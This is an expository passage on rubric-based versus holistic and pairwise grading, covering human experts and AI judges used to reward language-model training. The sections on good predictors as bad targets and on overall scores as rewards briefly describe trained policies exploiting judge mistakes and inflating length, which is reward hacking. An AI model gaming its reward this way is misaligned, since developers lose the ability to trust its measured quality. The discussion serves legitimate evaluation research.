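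Sadler also describes the faults of overall grading. An essay's mark can depend on the quality of the essays marked before it, on whether the examiner knows the student, or on whether the examiner has become more lenient while marking. He concludes that the problems with preset criteria do not alone justify overall judgment. The academics he describes generally trusted their overall impressions more than the totals, but their confidence doesn't show that those impressions were more accurate.

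### Choosing between whole scripts

Comparative judgment avoids both marks for separate criteria and absolute grades. Examiners read two whole scripts and choose the better one. After many such choices, a statistical model places all the scripts on one scale. In a common version, if scripts A and B have scale values a and b, the probability that an examiner prefers A is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

A script that leads another by 1 unit has a 73% chance of being chosen over it, and a script that leads by 2 units has an 88% chance. The model finds the values that best fit the examiners' choices. With 100 scripts there are 4,950 possible pairs, so examiners would normally compare only some of them.

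This method lets examiners take any interaction into account without writing it down. A harsh examiner and a lenient one can also make the same choices, so differences in harshness matter less. But a student whose script loses doesn't learn from the choice what was wrong with it. Consistent choices also don't prove that the scale measures quality, because examiners who all favour longer essays would produce a very consistent ranking by length.

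### When a sum beats the expert

The best evidence for adding up scores comes from research on prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Dawes (1979) recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the formulas predicted more accurately when the outcome and the information used to predict it were both numerical.

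Dawes also showed that the formula's weights hardly needed to be right. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes. "Copied weights" come from a formula fitted to the judges' predictions. The random weights were random in size but had the right sign.

| Prediction | Judges | Copied weights | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
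| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the judges in every row. The fourth row is less certain, because the judges' figure covers only 23 of the 111 students. A formula built to imitate the judges also beat them in every row, probably because it applied their priorities consistently.

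Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing and assessing the relevant information but bad at combining it. In a study he cites, doctors assessed features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula using the features they recorded did.

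Later reviews support Meehl's conclusion. *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that formulas almost always equalled or beat human judgment across 136 studies. The advantage was often modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies on health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

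*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. The figures are again correlations with the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Job advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
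| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Under the strictest correction for overfitting, the formula's advantage disappeared for two outcomes but did not reverse. In many of these studies, the experts had more information than the formula, so missing information can't explain their lower accuracy. Kuncel and colleagues also cite research that tested whether experts' judgments added useful insight beyond a weighted sum of the same information, and usually found little or none. This directly challenges Sadler, who expects experts to gain accuracy by noticing how qualities combine.

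Sadler knew of this research and argued that it doesn't apply to grading. A formula for predicting job performance can be tested against actual performance, but there is no independent measure of how good an essay is. The weights in a grading scheme are therefore a choice that nobody can check in the same way.

Dawes recommends simple sums even when the outcome can't be measured. His example is a dispute in Denver over police ammunition. Policymakers chose the aims (stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders), ballistics experts rated each bullet, and researchers gave the three aims equal weight. The city adopted a bullet that did better than the old one on all three. The case supports rating the aims separately, but it is little evidence for equal weights, since the new bullet would have scored higher than the old one under any positive weighting.

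### Why the weights matter so little

According to Dawes, simple sums work well only if each piece of information can be scaled so that a higher value predicts a better outcome, whatever the other values are. The effect can vary in size but not in direction. Dosage detail in the physician example from the first section breaks this condition because it does harm when the diagnosis is wrong.

The ellipse experiment shows how closely a sum can approximate a total when each feature always affects that total in the same direction. The experimenters gave each ellipse values i, j and k for its size, shape and greyness, and defined its total value as ij + jk + ik. Although every term is a product, an equally weighted sum of i, j and k had a correlation of 0.97 with the total.

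To see why, suppose all three values have the same average, μ, and write them as μ + x, μ + y and μ + z. The total becomes:

3μ² + 2μ(x + y + z) + (xy + yz + xz)

The middle part is an ordinary sum, and it dominates when μ is large compared with the deviations. If each value is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, independently of the others, the sum explains 96% of the variance, a correlation of 0.98. If the possible values are instead −1, 0 and 1, μ is zero, so the middle part is zero and so is the correlation. The formula is the same in both cases, so a sum's accuracy depends on the range of cases as well as on the interactions.

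### A good predictor can be a bad target

A correlation describes how well a score performs over a whole set of cases, but training pushes a policy toward whichever changes raise its score. In the physician example, the best additive score has a correlation of 0.96 with the physician's ratings, which is excellent by the standards of the prediction studies. But that score rewards adding dosage detail to a wrong diagnosis, and a policy that often gets the diagnosis wrong could exploit this error repeatedly.

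A criterion can also predict quality without contributing to it. Dawes reports that a score equal to how often a couple had sex minus how often they argued correctly classified 40 of 42 couples as happily or unhappily married. If someone paid couples according to this score, they could change both numbers without becoming happier.

Examinations have the same weakness. Suppose half the candidates are skilled, and 80% of the skilled candidates ask about allergies, compared with 30% of the others. A candidate who asks then has a 73% chance of being skilled. If a revision course teaches everyone to ask, that chance falls to 50%. The question is still worth asking, but it no longer helps the examiner identify the skilled candidates.

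Weights also matter more when criteria pull against each other. Dawes notes that the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated, so it makes little difference which one an examiner uses. If X and Y vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the two scores is:

(4 + 5ρ) ÷ (5 + 4ρ)

When ρ is −0.5, this falls to 0.50, and when ρ is −0.8, it is zero. Completeness and conciseness could easily be related this way among a policy's answers, especially once the policy has learned to add material. The choice of weights would then determine which answers training reinforces.

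Kuncel and colleagues argue that a weighted sum stays useful when circumstances change unless some weights switch from positive to negative. They say nobody has observed such a switch in the research on hiring. Training a language model could plausibly cause one, because extra detail can start to do harm as the model's answers grow longer.

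## Does judging the whole answer at once work better?

A judge that reads a whole answer and gives one verdict needs no fixed weights. It can reward dosage detail when the diagnosis is right and penalize it when the diagnosis is wrong, which no weighted sum of those two criteria can do. It is harder to establish whether AI judges do this in practice, partly because researchers use "holistic" for several different ways of grading.

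### Three meanings of "holistic"

| Method | What the judge reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit aggregation | One answer and the rubric | One score |
| Rubric-free score | One answer | One score |
| Pairwise preference | Two answers, sometimes with a rubric | The better answer, or a tie |

Chen and colleagues call a judgment holistic if it doesn't split quality into parts, and they treat it as a forerunner of rubric grading. Rao and Callison-Burch use the same word for a judge that reads the whole rubric in one call but still returns a verdict on each criterion, which a program can then add up into a score. Evidence for one method may not apply to the other.

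### Overall scores as a training reward

In an early direct comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same policy with additive scoring, implicit aggregation and two rewards that used no rubric. For one of these two rewards, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10. For the other, it also had a reference answer.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with the simple rating, it raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% in relative terms and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. The researchers describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but brittle.

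Their choice of weights may be part of the reason. They set the weights by hand at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. An answer therefore earned more for avoiding two pitfalls (1.8) than for meeting an essential criterion (1.0). The experiment compared only this set of weights with the judge's own weighting, and a different set might have done better.

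HealthBench adds up points, which should favour a policy trained on summed scores, so the choice of test doesn't explain the success of implicit aggregation. But an additive test can't show whether the answers account for dependencies between criteria. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would get high scores in both training and testing. Mahmoud and colleagues later found such exploitation with the same judge and the same policy model, Qwen2.5-7B. Both models date from 2024, and current judges may combine criteria better.

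In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Simple rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Implicit aggregation, AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Implicit aggregation, human-written rubric | 34.8 |
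| Implicit aggregation, AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

The best method, which used both a rubric and a reference answer, beat the simple rating by 12.0 points. A reference answer alone gained 7.8 points, and a rubric written without one gained 8.1. The benefits evidently overlap, since the separate gains add up to 15.9. All three rubric methods in this table used implicit aggregation, so the results support giving the judge criteria but not any particular way of combining them.

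Rubrics helped most when the training judge was the smallest model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, where they raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. The gain was only 0.1 points with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, 0.8 with the 32-billion and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, so it did not shrink steadily as judges got stronger. The researchers also report that rubrics made results more consistent across judges, but the range of scores narrowed only from 3.4 points to 2.9.

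### When criteria help an overall judgment

Pu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Anything*, tested whether criteria help a judge to score single answers and to choose between two. Their tasks mixed text, images, video and audio. The judge either gave its verdict directly or first worked through a checklist written for that request. Even with the checklist, the judge chose the final verdict itself, so the verdict was not a sum of item scores. The table covers tasks with written answers and shows results without the checklist before each arrow and with it after.

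| Judge | Correlation with people's scores | Agreement with people's choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 → 0.62 | 61.2 → 60.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 → 0.75 | 60.5 → 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 → 0.55 | 58.1 → 53.9 |

The checklist improved scoring for all three judges but improved choices only for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had also drafted the checklists. On tasks where the output was an image, video or sound, GPT-4o's agreement with people's choices fell from 52.6% to 30.3%. Pu and colleagues found that it sometimes described content that the outputs didn't contain. They also found that when a general criterion made little sense for the task, such as coherence for a sound clip, judges tended to declare a tie, while people went by overall performance. Perhaps a checklist helps more with scoring because a judge of a single answer has no other answer to compare it with. These judges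 are old, though, and stronger ones may handle irrelevant criteria better.

Results for essay marking are similarly mixed. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open models, giving them either the names of the qualities to score or the full rubric text. With the full text, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed better with human markers on a single overall score (0.60 against 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the full text lowered its average agreement on six separate qualities from 0.32 to 0.24, and on three qualities in another dataset from 0.41 to 0.39. The researchers suggest that long descriptions of several qualities interfere with each other.

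Agreement was higher for overall scores than for scores on separate criteria, but this doesn't show that overall scoring works better. The overall scores came from one set of essays and the criterion scores from two others, written by different students and graded on different scales. The study also didn't test whether the sum of the criterion scores would predict an overall score.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared three grading methods, using the same answers and judges for each. The judges labeled each answer as fully supported, partly supported or unsupported by a reference text. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. The judge either listed the answer's claims and checked each one, gave an overall verdict using a short rubric, or listed the reference's claims and checked that the answer covered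 them. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

| Dataset | Judge | Claims in the answer | Overall verdict | Claims in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
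| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 |

On ASQA, half of the answers omitted half of the reference. A judge that checks only the claims in such an answer finds nothing wrong with them, and GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of these answers as incomplete when it judged this way. Giving an overall verdict caught more of the omissions, and checking the answer against a list of what it should contain caught far more. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers repeat common misconceptions, checking the answer's claims worked at least as well as an overall verdict.

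The content of the judge's list therefore seems to matter more than whether it makes one. Part of the ASQA difference may come from the prompts' wording, because the overall prompt mentioned completeness and the main prompt for checking the answer's claims didn't. The result also depends on how strict the labels are. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by a looser standard, checking the answer's claims beat the overall verdict for every judge.

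A test on legal work also favours separate criteria. *Thomson* (2026) describes a method that derives criteria from a model answer to each question and scores precision and coverage separately. It reports that the method's scores matched the judgments of four legal experts much better than a single overall rating, which had a correlation of only about 0.35 with those judgments. The method's developers ran the test themselves.

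### Comparing two whole pieces of work

Some work is hard to grade in parts. A spreadsheet with perfect formulas is useless if the file won't open, but it might still get most of the points on a rubric with 30 criteria about the formulas. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having experts in 44 occupations compare whole deliverables. They compared AI work with a human professional's work without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts wrote down their reasons.

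Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Picking winners at random would produce 50% agreement, so the grader's margin over chance was about three-quarters as large as the experts'.

An AI judge can also compare two deliverables while consulting a rubric. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used this method on GDPval tasks, and three inexpensive judges gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. But the judges may have agreed because they share a bias, such as a preference for polished formatting.

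Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, compared preferences with rubric scores more directly. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The 51 lawyers produced about 1,500 judgments of each kind.

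| | Pairwise preference | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with intended quality | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single judgment. The researchers calculated them after pooling all the judgments on a task, about 17 for each pair of quality levels. Because there are only three levels to rank, a modest majority in the pooled judgments is enough to produce an almost perfect ranking.

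The rubrics may also have measured something other than the intended differences. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so most criteria didn't separate an excellent answer from an intermediate one. If the excellent answers really were better, that is a fault in these rubrics. But the researchers had defined quality through their instructions, then used pairwise verdicts from GPT-5.4 to help confirm that the levels were distinguishable. This check may have favoured differences that show up in a comparison.

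Length is a bigger complication. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated weaker answers to be the longer ones and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of pairwise preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applied to the whole study, that advantage would fall from 16.9 points to about 5.7, close to the rubric's 4.2. This calculation is rough because rubric scores may also have benefited from length, and some of the extra length may have been useful legal analysis.

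Eight AI judges also recovered the intended order better with preferences than with rubrics. Much of GPT-5.4's weakness with rubrics came from deductions, which cancelled out the extra points that better answers earned. Removing the deductions improved its results considerably but hardly changed the human scores.

*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a study of US exams in which comparing answers in pairs with the rubric in view only matched ordinary rubric grading. So comparing answers may have little advantage when the rubric is good and both methods use it.

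### Length, style and hidden weights

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) summarises three known biases of AI judges that compare answers: they are sensitive to the order of the answers, they reward length, and they favour their own writing. Judging the answers in both orders and averaging the results can reduce the first bias. The other two are harder to remove because an answer's length and authorship stay the same in either position.

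GDPval had some of these difficulties even though it used expert graders and careful blinding. The experts might still have recognised a model's style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to automated judges favouring their own responses, although stronger models' work is also harder to tell apart from a professional's.

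An overall preference also depends on unstated weights. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. Experts rated Claude's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested. A company that cares mainly about correct calculations might rank GPT-5 higher, but it can't reweight an overall preference. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work and layout more carefully, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Without separate verdicts on accuracy and appearance, nobody can tell how much of that gain came from fewer errors and how much from tidier layout.

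A model's overall scores don't always reward length more than people's do. In the essay study, word count correlated at 0.71 with the human markers' overall scores and at 0.47 with Llama 3.1 70B's. Kucia and colleagues infer that the model is less sensitive to verbosity. But noisier scores would also correlate less with length, and longer school essays may be better on average.

Giving the judge a rubric doesn't remove the bias in training. In the fixed-criteria experiment from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the policy trained with implicit aggregation still wrote more than three times as much as the untrained model.

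Mistakes are also harder to locate and correct. *SESSE* (2026) notes that when two judges give different overall verdicts, the verdicts don't show which aspect of quality they disagreed about. According to *SoK*, a model's preference-based rank can also change when it is compared with a different set of models.

A developer can ask the judge to explain its verdict. The judge's instructions in *WorkFactory* (2026) require it to name the criterion behind each decisive comparison, say which submission is better on it, and point to evidence in both. The stated reason may not be what decided the verdict, but a person can at least check the evidence.

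Preferences also fit GRPO less easily than scores do. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 judge calls, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Giving each answer an overall score takes 16 calls. Checking each criterion in a separate call takes about 120, assuming 7.5 criteria per rubric, the average in the study by Gunjal and colleagues.

### Which interactions can a joint reading capture?

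In principle, an overall verdict can reflect any interaction between criteria. A judge can withhold credit for a precise dose of the wrong drug or for half a prescription, count a repeated requirement once, and decide from the user's request whether brevity or detail matters more. The judge can also mark down an answer for a fault the rubric doesn't mention. Unlike GEAR, this approach doesn't require anyone to list the dependencies in advance.

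But a judge can also produce an overall score by counting. Gunjal and colleagues told their judge to consider the criteria "holistically". They also said that an answer violating several criteria should score lower and one satisfying all of them should score higher. A judge could follow these instructions by counting the criteria each answer satisfies. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, some judges sided with the majority of criteria even though their instructions prohibited it.

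A coarse scale can hide an interaction too. The physician in the first section rated the four answers 20, 15, 60 and 90 out of 100. On a scale from 1 to 10, these round to 2, 2, 6 and 9. Adding dosage detail to a wrong diagnosis no longer lowers the score, so a policy trained on these scores can't learn to leave that detail out.

Halo is harder to detect when a judge gives only an overall score. With separate scores, a researcher can check whether errors on different criteria are correlated. An overall score consists entirely of the general impression that causes halo, and a researcher can't tell from it whether the judge marked an answer down because the wrong diagnosis made the dose dangerous or because the writing was clumsy.

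Even a judge with the right information may score an answer highly despite a serious error. *SoK* describes a Polish study of the exam for a public-procurement appeals board. An AI judge that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. If an error should always make an answer fail, a gate is safer than relying on the judge.

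### Combining criteria with an overall verdict

He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, combine an overall score with a weighted sum. A language model compares criteria in pairs to set the weights, much like the comparison weights described earlier. The final score is:

final score = α × weighted sum + (1 − α) × overall score, where α = e^(−7c)

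Here c measures how much the model's comparisons of the criteria contradict each other. The weighted sum gets about 70% of the influence when c is 0.05 and about 50% when c is 0.10.

The researchers tested this method, DualJudge, on 620 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly with scores from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Overall score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
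| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4 | 87.2 |

The combination helped the weaker judges most and did not help the strongest. Gunjal and colleagues similarly found a larger benefit for their smallest judge. In contrast, Shen and colleagues found that poor rubrics lowered accuracy on JudgeBench. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, which are common with whole-number scores but rare with weighted sums. The method also requires more computation, because the judge has to produce both scores and compare the criteria.

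DualJudge is not designed to preserve interactions between criteria. Its weighted sum contains none, so the combined score keeps only a share 1 − α of any interaction in the overall score. If the overall score captured the physician's full 35 points and α were 0.7, the combined score would keep about 10 of them. When the comparisons between criteria are perfectly consistent, α is 1 and the overall score has no influence. But even consistent weights can't make credit for the dose depend on the diagnosis.

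Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, let the judge combine the criteria itself after comparing two answers on each one. Their method predicts which of two programs people will prefer:

1. The judge writes criteria for the request with both programs in view.
2. For each criterion, it names the better program, calls a tie or reports that the evidence is insufficient.
3. It splits tied criteria into narrower ones and compares the programs again.
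4. It repeats each comparison with the programs in the opposite order and discards any verdict that changes.
5. A final call reads the remaining verdicts and chooses the better program or a tie.

Li and colleagues used a final judge instead of a weighted sum to combine the criteria, because a large difference in correctness may outweigh several small advantages in style. With the same model as judge, their method was 66.3% accurate, compared with 60.4% for a single overall verdict. Earlier methods that scored each program separately against generated criteria did worse than the single verdict. Part of the improvement comes from written guidance based on people's choices in a fifth of the dataset, not from the new way of combining criteria.

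The judge's final decision can still hide a trade-off, but the earlier verdicts on each criterion remain available. If four criteria favour one program and the judge chooses the other because it is the only one that runs, a developer can see the conflict and decide whether running should always outweigh those four criteria.
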